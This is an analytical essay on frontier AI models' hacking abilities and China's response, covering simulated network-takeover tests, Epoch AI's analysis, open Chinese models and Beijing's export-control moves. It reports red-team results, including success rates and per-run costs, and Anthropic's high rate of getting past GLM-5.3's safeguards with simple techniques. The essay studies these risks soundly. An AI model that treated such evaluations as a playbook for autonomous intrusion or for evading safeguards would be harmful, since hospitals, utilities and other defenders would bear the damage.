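The other kind tests whether a model can complete a long attack. The institute built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking full control of it requires 32 steps, which a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

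The institute has since tested newer models and built harder networks.

| Reported | Model | Simulated network | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview, first version tested | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
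| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

In May the AI Security Institute reported that no model had previously completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial equipment. Glasswing's members had the newer version of Mythos Preview, so the April result understates the capability of the model Anthropic had given them.

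Zero Energy is a much harder test, with stronger security controls. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the test's builders left no deliberate way in, so the models had to find their own. The quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). OpenAI's models had their safeguards switched off, and a set-up error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start.

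All three networks are easier targets than a well-run Chinese bank. In The Last Ones and Cooling Tower, the model starts with access to the network, and setting off an alarm carries no penalty. No security team was watching Zero Energy either. After the April test, the institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself, but it couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The December results make that uncertainty less reassuring, though they concern OpenAI's models. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by saying organisations must reassess their resilience now.

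*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), published in June by the research group Epoch AI, considers whether Mythos was really a leap or Anthropic had exaggerated. It separates finding a flaw from exploiting one, because an attacker has to do both.

Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks of models' ability to exploit flaws into a single score and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Much of Mythos Preview's lead came from newer, harder tests, because the top models already scored close to the maximum on older ones such as CyberGym, the source of The Next Web's 83% figure. Mythos 5 was only modestly better than Mythos Preview. In one test of complete attacks, it succeeded 36.7% of the time, compared with 29.2% for Mythos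 Preview and 16.6% for Claude Opus 4.8.

The gain in finding flaws is harder to measure because there is no good public benchmark for it. Epoch AI looked at how many serious flaws 21 organisations had recorded. The number was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, just after Glasswing began. But companies were also searching much harder than before, because Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use of the model. Older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid to run them as much.

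The curl project, which makes software for transferring data, offers a cleaner comparison because its developers had reportedly already searched the code with several AI tools. Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead developer saw no sign that it did better than the earlier tools. But curl is only one project, and its code is unusually well checked. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated Mythos as highly as elite human researchers.

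Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos improved on them there mainly by raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws matter. If that's right, Mythos's clearest advance is in writing working exploits, the skill attackers need most. A working exploit also helps defenders by proving that a flaw is real, but they can repair the flaw without one.

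Mythos's lead over other American models soon shrank. By late June, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that an updated GPT-5.5-Cyber beat Mythos 5 on key benchmarks. Chen named both models in September, which describes China's problem better than The Next Web's "one American model", because OpenAI would still have had a comparable system if Anthropic had deleted Mythos that month.

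### Skill, scale and speed

Graham Webster argues that a model is only part of a threat, because someone needs the expertise and resources to use it. In April, a skilled security team used Mythos and Anthropic's computing power to find alarming flaws. An amateur with the same model might have found far less. Webster was mainly asking whether powerful open Chinese models would endanger China. He considered whether any attackers already had the skill, computers and motive but lacked a better model, and answered "maybe and maybe not".

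Webster thinks Mythos changes China's position less than it might seem. The US government already had the skill and the computers to spy on Chinese systems and sabotage them, so China goes from being very vulnerable to being "vulnerable in a new way".

Early users partly supported Webster. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) suggested in May that results might depend more on how well people directed the models and checked their work than on fully autonomous hacking. But someone quoted in Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) said Mythos could find more than earlier models did, and from less careful instructions, which lowers the skill required.

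A group that Anthropic described in September shows why Webster's argument may not hold for long. Martin reports that this Chinese-speaking group used Claude to run what Anthropic called an "autonomous vulnerability research program" and found several zero-day flaws in a major security product. Anthropic identified two of the operators as undergraduates at a university in Hunan. They may be exceptionally good, and nobody has shown how much Claude helped them. Still, a security agency would once have needed experienced staff for that kind of work.

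Webster also says little about scale. An intelligence agency that can break into almost any Chinese company still can't break into all of them, because it has a limited number of experts. Suppose it has 50 people who can each take over a network like The Last Ones in 20 hours. Working 40 hours a week, they could take over about 100 such networks a week. If each attempt cost as much as GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run, 10,000 attempts on a network like Zero Energy would cost $500,000. Real networks have defenders, and somebody at the agency would still have to decide what to do with the results. But the agency could afford to attack a county water company that would never have been worth a week of an expert's time.

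Zhou similarly argues that attack and defence stayed roughly in balance for 30 years because serious flaws were hard to find, so only a few elite teams had a supply of them. OODA Loop's *China’s cybersecurity industry needs its own Mythos model, 360 founder warns* reports his claim that Mythos made finding such flaws a hundred times faster, which is much more than Epoch AI's evidence supports. But costs don't need to fall a hundredfold to make minor targets worth attacking.

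Speed matters most after a developer publishes a patch. Attackers can study the patch to find the flaw it fixes, then attack anyone who hasn't installed it. In Anthropic's tests with Firefox and Windows patches, Mythos could often build the exploit needed for such an attack. A hospital in Sichuan that installs updates every three months might once have been safe because few people could build an exploit that quickly. Wu Hequan, of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, said at the June conference that defenders who wait for an attack before responding will always be half a beat behind, and that time is the greatest advantage of attacks by AI agents.

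In June the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that frontier models could change hacking within months. Martin writes that reports of software flaws then reached record levels, but that by mid-September nobody had seen a proportionate rise in attacks. That is reassuring about criminals, because victims usually notice when their files are locked, but much less so about spies, who try not to be noticed.

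Webster is probably right about China's most important systems, which American agencies were presumably trying to enter long before Mythos. The model makes more difference to the thousands of hospitals, water companies and local governments that weren't worth an expert's time.

### Has the US government used Mythos against China?

Chen makes no such accusation in his article. This is weak evidence that nothing has happened, since his ministry might not have noticed an intruder or might prefer to watch one quietly.

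There is better evidence that American officials can get access. Webster remarks in passing that the US government "already has it if it wants it". The National Security Agency, which spies on foreign networks and protects American ones, helped test Fable's safeguards in June, according to the official who spoke to Axios. Anthropic has also promised the government early access to new models. But none of this shows that an American agency has used such a model to hack a Chinese power station.

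Chinese planners have reason to worry about an attack even without proof that one has occurred, because they know that a rival intelligence service can probably use Mythos and has an obvious motive. Most governments would prepare for that.

### The defender's disadvantage

Repairs to open-source software are public code that anyone can read. A developer in Shenzhen whose video app uses FFmpeg can install the repair for the 16-year-old flaw, just as an American developer can. The IDC analysts' complaint that Chinese companies couldn't get information on flaws or guidance on repairs is therefore too strong for open-source software.

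The analysts were right that Chinese companies learn about flaws later than Glasswing members do. A member that finds a flaw can start protecting its own systems before the patch is public. A Chinese company learns about the flaw when the patch is released, at the same time as criminals who read its code. If the company installs the patch the same day, it is not much worse off for the delay, but if it waits until the next holiday, it may be more exposed than it was before the flaw became public.

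Software that only Chinese institutions use gets much less help. The first members of a defence alliance that Zhou announced in June include the makers of the Kylin and UnionTech operating systems, Dameng's databases, Kingdee's business software and Phytium's processors. China has promoted products like these to reduce its dependence on foreign technology. Few Glasswing members run them, so few have reason to search them for flaws.

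Kylin is built on Linux, so its developers can adopt many of the Linux fixes that Mythos prompts, if they act quickly, but Dameng has to find the flaws in its database itself. An American agency that wanted to read a Chinese ministry's records would have good reason to look for those flaws too, if it could get a copy of the software. Replacing foreign software protects the ministry from flaws that an American supplier might plant, but it also makes the ministry rely on products that fewer people check.

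Jordan Schneider, who hosts ChinaTalk, predicted in May that if a Chinese lab matched Mythos nine months later, the rest of the world might by then have repaired its software, and China would have the most flaws left for criminals to use. He imagined them holding a water treatment plant to ransom. The delay was shorter than that. In December the AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that a Chinese model was about level with Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks. The model's weights had been public since November, so both criminals and Dameng can download it.

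Chinese defenders still had useful tools in the meantime. If Epoch AI is right that earlier models were already good at finding flaws, a Chinese bank could have found many of its own with the models it had, though without Mythos's help in sorting the results. Zhou said 360's new tool had found 3,432 flaws, of which regulators had confirmed 105. Some of the others may be waiting for review, but somebody has to check every one, so a model that raises fewer false alarms saves a great deal of work.

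The lack of Mythos therefore seems to have slowed Chinese defenders and added to their work more than it kept them from learning about vulnerabilities. The effect was probably greatest for makers of Chinese software with small security teams, and smallest for organisations that run well-known open-source programs and update them promptly.

### Who hears about a weakness first

China is also at a disadvantage because the American companies learn things from models they haven't released. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. While testing unreleased models, each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first. They didn't name the algorithms or publish their methods.

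The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and didn't affect the newer American post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand future quantum computers. Both now plan to finish switching their systems to those standards in the first half of 2027. The Record reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency, after a briefing from the Americans, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use. The Financial Times reported that the findings don't break RSA-2048, a standard that protects online finance.

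A researcher who finds a flaw in Firefox usually tells Mozilla privately and gives it time to publish a fix. No single company can fix a weakness in a mathematical method that thousands of products use, so informing a government first is reasonable. The National Security Agency can use an early warning to protect American networks, and may have been doing so on 2 December, when it urged operators of the most sensitive ones to "immediately accelerate" their switch. But it could also look for foreign messages that the weakness might let it read. Nothing in the statement suggests that it has done this, and without knowing the algorithms, outsiders can't tell whether it would work.

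The US government can also decide which other governments to tell, and it told Britain. China could have learned from the public statement that some widely used encryption is weaker than people thought, and that the post-quantum standards are supposed to be safe. It would then have to either trust two American companies about the safety of those standards and adopt them, even though they are American, or develop its own replacements without knowing exactly what had failed. China also has its own encryption standards, and the companies haven't said whether the weaknesses affect those.

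So a Chinese bank planning its own switch can't tell from the statement which systems to convert first. An American bank may not know either, but the US government knows and can warn it.

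## Would Beijing leave its own Mythos-level model open?

Beijing has already left one Mythos-level model open. Since November 2026 anyone has been able to download Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI that British testers found about as good at hacking as Claude Mythos 5. But the best American models had become more capable by then, and in October the Chinese government had proposed export rules that it could use to stop a later release.

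Publishing weights becomes a better test of China's commitment to openness as Chinese models become more dangerous. China wins customers and goodwill, and risks almost nothing, when Alibaba publishes a model that can translate menus and fix a slow website. But if the model can also take over a hospital's network in Chengdu, publishing it gives that ability to every criminal who can pay for the hardware. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study from Britain's AI Security Institute, notes that publishing weights can't be undone.

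Trivium China's *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026) points to the danger that American hackers who can't get Mythos could use an open Chinese equivalent to attack China. They could also use it on other countries, which might then blame Beijing. Webster thinks a disaster traced to a Chinese model could bring recriminations like those over Covid.

### The July talks on restricting access

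On 7 July Reuters reported that the Commerce Ministry had spent the previous month talking to companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models. Reuters cited three people familiar with the talks, according to *Beijing considering restricting access to China's leading AI models* (Knobloch). The talks covered both open and closed models, including some not yet released, according to the summary of the Reuters report in *China mulls limiting foreign access to advanced AI models* (Nusca, 2026).

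According to *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), a brief from the Washington think tank FDD, the officials wanted simple licences for weaker models and much closer control and monitoring of the strongest. The ministry also wanted tougher criminal penalties for anyone who distilled Chinese models, which it was considering around the time Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of distilling Claude.

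Trivium China points out that Chinese regulators lacked a standard procedure for blocking a model before its release or deciding who could use it. They could still have contacted the company directly. According to ChinaTalk, a developer with a dangerous model would probably seek informal approval anyway, for fear of a later crackdown.

Reuters' sources described talks but no decision. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* found no published regulation behind the reports, only the meetings and one unofficial proposal from a group of legal scholars.

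### Tiered governance

That proposal came from Chen Bing of Nankai University. He presented it in May at a roundtable held by the intellectual property court of the Supreme People's Court. Cheung and Wang describe his three tiers:

- Developers of basic, general-purpose open-source technology would only have to file details with regulators.
- Strategic and frontier technology would need a security assessment and face real export controls.
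- Developers would in principle keep core technology that bears on national security closed, or open it only in a limited way under strict control.

Under Chen's scheme, whoever sorts the models would decide how open China is, because a Chinese Mythos could go in either of the upper tiers. It would be a frontier model, so Moonshot might be able to publish it after an assessment. But it could also break into power companies, so an official could easily classify it as a matter of national security.

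Another scholar, Huang Li, wants a list of models that nobody may publish, including any whose weights someone could use to find flaws in computer systems. Taken literally, this would ban the publication of almost every good coding model, because finding flaws is part of a programmer's job.

In late July the state broadcaster's account Yuyuantantian explained the idea of tiers to a general audience, which made it more than an academic proposal, though still not a policy. Kristy Loke, a contributor to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), expects Beijing to keep exploring risk tiers and testing before release, and sees little reason for it to ban powerful open models altogether. She bases this on Beijing's record since 2023 of issuing narrow prohibitions while telling regulators not to discourage innovation.

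### What Beijing let Moonshot publish

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July, nine days after the Reuters report, and uploaded the weights on 27 July, a day early. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, wrote that he was surprised Beijing still allowed anyone to publish a model this capable.

The British and American governments tested Kimi K3 before its weights came out, and published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* on 23 July 2026. CAISI is the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The testers used The Last Ones, the simulated company network on which Britain had tested Mythos Preview, and ExploitBench, which here consisted of 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. ExploitBench gives partial credit for unfinished exploits.

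| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 (Z.ai, June 2026) | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| Flaws the model exploited to run its own code, out of 41 | 0 | | 20 on average |
| Average progress through The Last Ones, out of 32 steps | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| Complete takeovers of The Last Ones | 1 of 10 | | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 for the two best |

The American score on ExploitBench comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The missing exploits matter most in these results, because an attacker who can't run code on the target has achieved little. On the simulated network, Kimi K3 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 had in April. Its single complete takeover still led the testers to conclude that Kimi K3 could attack a small, weakly defended company by itself, once someone had given it access to the network.

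Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from trying to build exploits or carry out attacks. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so the table shows a wider gap than a criminal would find. A criminal could download Kimi K3 and use all of its ability, but to do the same with a closed American model, they would have to open an account and get past the filters without the company noticing. The testers called their results preliminary because the way Moonshot hosted the model limited how many tests they could run.

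At the World AI Conference that month, the heads of Chinese labs told Alvin Wang Graylin that the government wasn't pressing them to close their models. To reconcile this with the Reuters report, Graylin suggested that the labs might not yet have known about the plans, that officials might have disagreed among themselves, or that the government might have planned something narrower than a general move to closed weights. Z.ai must have known about the plans, since it had attended the ministry's meetings. The rules the ministry proposed in October best fit a narrower plan, though officials may also have disagreed.

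Webster suggests why Beijing could tolerate the risk. He doubts that officials fear dissidents with open models, because the government already watches Chinese networks closely. China also benefits from being slightly behind. If a new kind of model turns out to be disastrous, the Americans will probably find out first, and Beijing will have time to hold back the Chinese version. Rather than do that, it might order labs to leave dangerous material out of the training data or teach the model to refuse. Those measures work better for an online service than for published weights, because users can remove the safeguards from weights they download.

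### Z.ai's two-week delay

Z.ai treated its next model with more caution. When it announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, it said the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it would wait two weeks before publishing the weights, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Security partners vetted by Z.ai tested the model in the meantime, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains. Then Z.ai released it to everyone.

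eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports Z.ai's own figures for the model. By those figures, GLM-5.3 scored slightly higher than Mythos 5 at reproducing known flaws (84.5% against 83.8% on CyberGym) but much lower at exploiting them (54.4% against 78.0% on ExploitBench). Z.ai also published a list of 2,436 flaws it had identified in 269 open-source projects.

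Anthropic rated GLM-5.3 more highly than those exploit scores suggest. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues wrote in Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that models like Mythos Preview "have now arrived" in the hands of attackers. In Anthropic's run of ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). Anthropic counted only complete exploits and compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, its April model, which may explain much of the difference from Z.ai's figures.

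Anthropic also got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques that didn't work on its own safeguarded models. Anthropic has a commercial interest in making open Chinese models look dangerous. The weakness of the safeguards matters less than those percentages suggest, because anyone who runs an open model on their own machines can get round its safeguards, however strong they are, as CAISI had already noted in its assessment of GLM-5.2.

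The engineer at Z.ai who played down the security risk to Cheung and Wang was right that most people lack the hardware. *Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities Are Real* (Park, 2026) puts Kimi K3 at 2.8 trillion parameters, far too many for a home computer. But attackers can rent hardware. UK AISI estimated that one full run at The Last Ones cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 at Z.ai's advertised prices, and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, though V4-Pro did worse. A criminal gang can afford many such runs.

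The expected attacks hadn't appeared by early October, so Beijing had no public disaster to react to. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, cites the researcher Nathan Lambert, who found that more than a month after the release, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Some attacks may have gone uncounted, because victims don't always know which model an intruder used.

In July, ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* described three possibilities for a Chinese Mythos-level model: the lab publishes it as usual, ministries and trusted companies get it first, or the state keeps it secret. Jordan Schneider put the odds at 20%, 65% and 15%, respectively. Irene Zhang thought secrecy most likely, at 45%, and pointed out that China had hidden its nuclear weapons programme and whole industrial cities.

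GLM-5.3's release fell between an ordinary release and trusted access. Partners got the model first, but only for two weeks, and there is no sign that a ministry ran the arrangement. Z.ai may have chosen the delay with the Commerce Ministry's July questions in mind, but nobody has reported that it did. The government could still be keeping a better model to itself.

### How long China took to catch up

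During 2026, estimates of China's lag ranged from about four months to eight. They measured different things.

| Date | Estimate | Source | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| By May | 8 months behind | McGuire | American lead in AI generally |
| July | As little as 4 months from a Mythos-like model | The Strategist | Estimates it doesn't attribute |
| July | 4 to 7 months behind | UK AISI | Hacking tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro |
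| August | About 6 months behind | Webster | Common view in Silicon Valley of the best open Chinese models |
| September | About 4 months behind | CAISI, cited by EconoTimes | Combined results of GLM-5.3's hacking tests |

*Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*, published in the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *The Strategist*, gives the only estimate in the table that predicts a date. The others describe how far behind existing models were. In June, Z.ai co-founder Tang Jie had made a looser prediction, telling Elon Musk on X that China would match Mythos before the end of the year.

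UK AISI, which explained its method most fully, looked for older closed models that had done as well as each new open one. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On longer simulated attacks, it matched only Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. Open models released between January and September 2025 had trailed by 6 to 10 months, so the gap was closing. But UK AISI warned that its results didn't predict whether open models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview had made in April.

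They did repeat it quickly. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, so a lag of four months pointed to early August, six to early October and eight to early December. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. If Anthropic's count of complete exploits is the right measure, the four-month estimate was almost exactly right. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out in November, about five months after Mythos 5, the model it matched, so Tang was right with weeks to spare.

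McGuire's eight-month estimate was too long for hacking, though it may have been fair for AI as a whole. All these comparisons use the dates companies announced their models. Anthropic and OpenAI test models for some time before announcing them, so the real American lead is probably longer.

When Moonshot and Z.ai released their open models, the American government already had one at least as good at hacking. Beijing has therefore never had to decide whether to publish the world's best hacking model.

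### Companies that close models for money

A Chinese lab may also keep a model closed because it wants to charge for it. ByteDance publishes some of its models but keeps Doubao and its main image and video generators closed. Semafor's *China's AI ecosystem gears up to challenge US* (2026) mentioned a report in August that ByteDance was developing a rival to Mythos. If ByteDance finishes one, it will probably keep it closed too, which wouldn't be proof of a government ban.

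Alibaba has changed course more than once. In January 2026 Chinese media reported a dispute between Alibaba's engineers, who wanted to publish all the weights, and its managers, who cared more about income from selling access. The company then offered the most powerful version of Qwen 3.6 only as an online service, and kept Qwen 3.7 closed. On 19 July it announced that Qwen 3.8 would be open.

The Strategist attributes Alibaba's decision to Xi's call for openness two days earlier. The timing fits, but Webster also mentions a commercial reason. With Qwen 3.8, Alibaba followed Moonshot in seeking a share of the revenue from other companies that host the model and sell access to it. If they pay, Alibaba can publish the weights and still earn some money when customers buy access from those companies. The lab leaders who spoke to Graylin also called Alibaba's earlier moves to closed models a business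 decision.

Moonshot has had the same argument. In May its technicians told the Strategist's writer, who was visiting China, that the research team preferred open models and the marketing team wanted the higher revenue from closed ones. Chinese officials seem content to let companies settle this themselves. At the conference in Shanghai, the chair of a meeting on AI governance praised open source in a statement but told governments to respect companies' choices on matters such as intellectual property.

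If Beijing cut foreigners off completely from a Mythos-level model, it would hurt the Chinese labs it wants to support. Graylin reports that Chinese labs earn little at home from chatbots and other text services, and that a growing share of their revenue comes from abroad. Beijing could avoid most of the damage by letting foreigners pay to use the model without giving them a copy.

### The October export rules

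On 16 October the Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed rules that come close to this. The rules would add 40 technologies to China's export control list, 23 of them in AI and the rest in biomedicine and solar power. They would ban exports of 14 and restrict exports of the other 26, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). The Commerce Ministry called the revision routine.

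Suppose Z.ai builds a successor to GLM-5.3, and a bank in Jakarta wants to use it. Under the draft, what Z.ai may do depends on how it supplies the model:

- The bank can use the model over the internet without an export licence, because the Commerce Ministry doesn't count remote use as an export. The US Commerce Department took the same view until its June order against Anthropic.
- If Z.ai installs a copy on the bank's own servers and the model contains restricted technology, the export rules apply.
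- If Z.ai wants to publish the weights for everyone, the ministry promises simplified licensing, as AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) calls the licensing automatic.
- Once weights are public, they fall outside the rules altogether, so the bank can download them from Hugging Face.

This changes little for most models but creates a difficulty for one like Mythos. The ministry wants to ban exports of AI for generating or altering malicious code, and to restrict exports of AI that helps find software flaws. GLM-5.3 has both abilities, although Z.ai sells it as a general-purpose model. If officials applied the ban only to tools built for hacking, Z.ai could keep publishing its models. If they applied it to any model that can write an exploit, they could block the export of every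 strong Chinese model, and the promise of easy licences for open source would mean very little.

One part of the scheme took effect at once, requiring exporters from 16 October to register certain technology transfers while the ministries finish the list. Six days later, Yuyuantantian announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them abroad. The government therefore now learns of at least some open releases in advance, and it let the two companies go ahead in its first publicised use of that power.

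Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, after registration had begun. This is better evidence of official tolerance than the release of Kimi K3 in July, when the government had no such procedure, whether or not Moonshot had to register. The ministries hadn't issued the final list by 22 October, and the public had until 15 November to comment. Coverage of the draft doesn't mention any finished model that Beijing has blocked, but a government that kept a model secret would be unlikely to announce it.

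### What each outcome would show

The releases so far don't settle whether Beijing supports openness for what China gains from it or as protection from foreign control. All the published models trailed the best American ones, so they show only that Beijing meant what it said about openness when openness required little sacrifice. Releasing more models that trail the American ones wouldn't settle the question either.

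If Beijing forbids labs to publish their strongest models but gives copies to Chinese ministries and banks, it would protect China's independence but not Brazil's. Brazil would have to use those models over the internet, and Beijing could order the supplier to cut off its access. The October draft already makes it easier for Brazil to rent a restricted model than to install its own copy, unless the developer publishes the weights.

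A longer version of Z.ai's delay would be more ambiguous, because Anthropic also gave defenders a head start, and under this plan everyone would get the weights eventually. Who got the model early would then matter. If Beijing gave early access to hospitals in Indonesia as well as in China, that would suggest it cared about the security of the countries it had invited into WAICO.

Beijing's support for open models would be tested most if Chinese labs overtook the Americans, so that each release gave the US government something it lacked, or if someone used Chinese weights to shut down a Chinese power station. If Beijing still allowed publication then, that would be strong evidence that it supports openness on principle. A decision to stop wouldn't prove that its earlier support was insincere, because it could still want Brazil to have good AI without wanting to publish a model that can be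 used as a weapon.

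## Did being refused access change what Beijing did?

Anthropic refused a Chinese request for access to Mythos in April 2026, and nobody has reported that Beijing offered anything to change the company's mind. In September China agreed to hold talks with the United States about AI and to set up a channel for dealing with AI incidents. The published terms don't mention access to Mythos, and Beijing had other reasons to talk, though a supporter of withholding the model might count both agreements as results of leverage.

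### The request in Singapore

In April, a representative of a Chinese think tank pressed Anthropic officials for access to Mythos at a closed-door meeting in Singapore, and they refused. The meeting, hosted by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, was a Track 2 dialogue, in which people speak unofficially about matters their governments may later take up in formal talks. The New York Times reported the exchange in May, and Telecom Live's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks* summarises the Times story.

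American officials told the Times that Beijing had almost certainly approved the think tank's request for access to Mythos. If they were right, this is stronger evidence that the Chinese government wanted the model than anything in Bloomberg's August report, because someone asked for it. But "almost certainly" suggests that the officials were inferring Beijing's approval, and the think tank could have had its own reasons for asking. The summary doesn't name the think tank or explain what it wanted to do with the model.

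It doesn't mention an offer in return, either. A think tank couldn't have promised much on Beijing's behalf, though it could have hinted at what Beijing might do. Officials at the White House National Security Council were alarmed when they heard about the request, which suggests they weren't hoping to trade access for something. So the episode supports one of the four conditions for leverage, that China wants access, but counts against another, that Beijing could expect to get access by making a concession.

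### The May summit in Beijing

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. That week Semafor called Anthropic's refusal a sign that the rivalry over technology could threaten his talks with Xi Jinping on AI safety. It also reported that analysts thought Beijing was unlikely to agree to significant limits on AI.

The May summit was a better time to trade access for a concession than either of the later summits, because Mythos Preview was five weeks old and no Chinese lab had published anything close to it. But the main Chinese commitments were on American soybeans, energy and aircraft, according to Asia Times (2026). The Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) found few major new deals of any kind.

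On AI, the visit produced hopes for more talks. A commentary from Fudan University said the meeting had helped to bring AI into "a more pragmatic framework for bilateral strategic dialogue". DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* expressed less certainty about what the newly announced consultation channels would achieve. Neither the hoped-for talks nor the channels amount to a Chinese concession on AI, and the two governments had already held a dialogue on AI safety in 2024, two years before Mythos.

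### Threats in July, countermeasures in August

The next attempt to put pressure on Beijing came after Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July, when the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, raised the possibility of sanctions on Chinese developers found to have stolen American intellectual property. He didn't specify the sanctions. He was referring to distillation, a form of copying that Anthropic had accused Chinese labs of.

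China's Commerce Ministry replied on 27 July. Global Times' *China slams US’ planned probe, sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that a spokesperson called the threats "typical acts of AI hegemony" and promised "all necessary measures" if the United States substantially harmed China's interests. The spokesperson said the accusations had no factual basis and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. The ministry also pointed out that nearly 200 American start-ups had asked Washington not to cut off their access to Chinese open models.

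Moonshot put Kimi K3's weights online the same day, so Bessent's threat evidently hadn't persuaded it to hold back the model that provoked him. But the ministry's statement ended by asking Washington to strengthen dialogue on AI. Beijing was publicly asking for talks two months before it agreed to them in Washington, which makes it seem less likely that the Americans had to pressure China into agreeing.

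*China is getting more anxious about Mythos ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), a Bloomberg report of 4 August carried in full by The Business Times, cited sources who said that China wasn't preparing any immediate action against Anthropic or other American AI developers. They said officials were drawing up possible responses, including sanctions and adding American AI companies to a list of restricted entities, in case the United States acted against Chinese AI companies. The sources also said that Beijing wanted to keep relations fairly warm before Xi's visit and was looking for a "win-win" approach to the AI talks.

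These plans were meant to deter American sanctions. Bloomberg's account does not suggest that Beijing would punish Anthropic for withholding Mythos or reward it for granting access.

China announced countermeasures the next day, but for other reasons. According to China Daily's *Measures unveiled to counter US curbs* (2026), the Commerce Ministry tightened controls on exports of drones and drone parts to the United States and banned dealings with six American entities that it said had supported sanctions over Xinjiang. It also opened a national security investigation into imported printers and copiers that run foreign software. The ministry blamed American restrictions on Chinese telecoms operators, routers, submarine cables and robots, among other things. It didn't mention Mythos, and it called its response "overall restrained".

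The printer investigation is the closest of these to the argument over Mythos because both reflect distrust of foreign software inside Chinese offices. But the investigation concerned equipment those offices already had, while the complaint about Mythos was that China couldn't get it.

### Why penalties would hardly hurt Anthropic

Sanctions work best on a company with something to lose in the country that imposes them. Anthropic gave up its Chinese customers voluntarily, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025) reported, so a ban by Beijing on its sales in China would have little effect.

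Chinese programmers who use Claude despite Anthropic's rule against it would be the most affected. Anthropic would lose whatever they pay, but Beijing would be helping the company enforce a rule it has struggled to enforce alone. Alibaba's July ban on using Claude Code at work had a similar effect.

China can do much more damage to companies that need its materials. On 22 June it put ten American companies on its export control list, including the rare-earth producers MP Materials and USA Rare Earth. Rare earths are metals used in the strong magnets inside car motors and missiles. Mining Weekly's *China places two US rare earths producers on export control list* explains that both companies are part of Washington's effort to build supply chains that don't depend on China.

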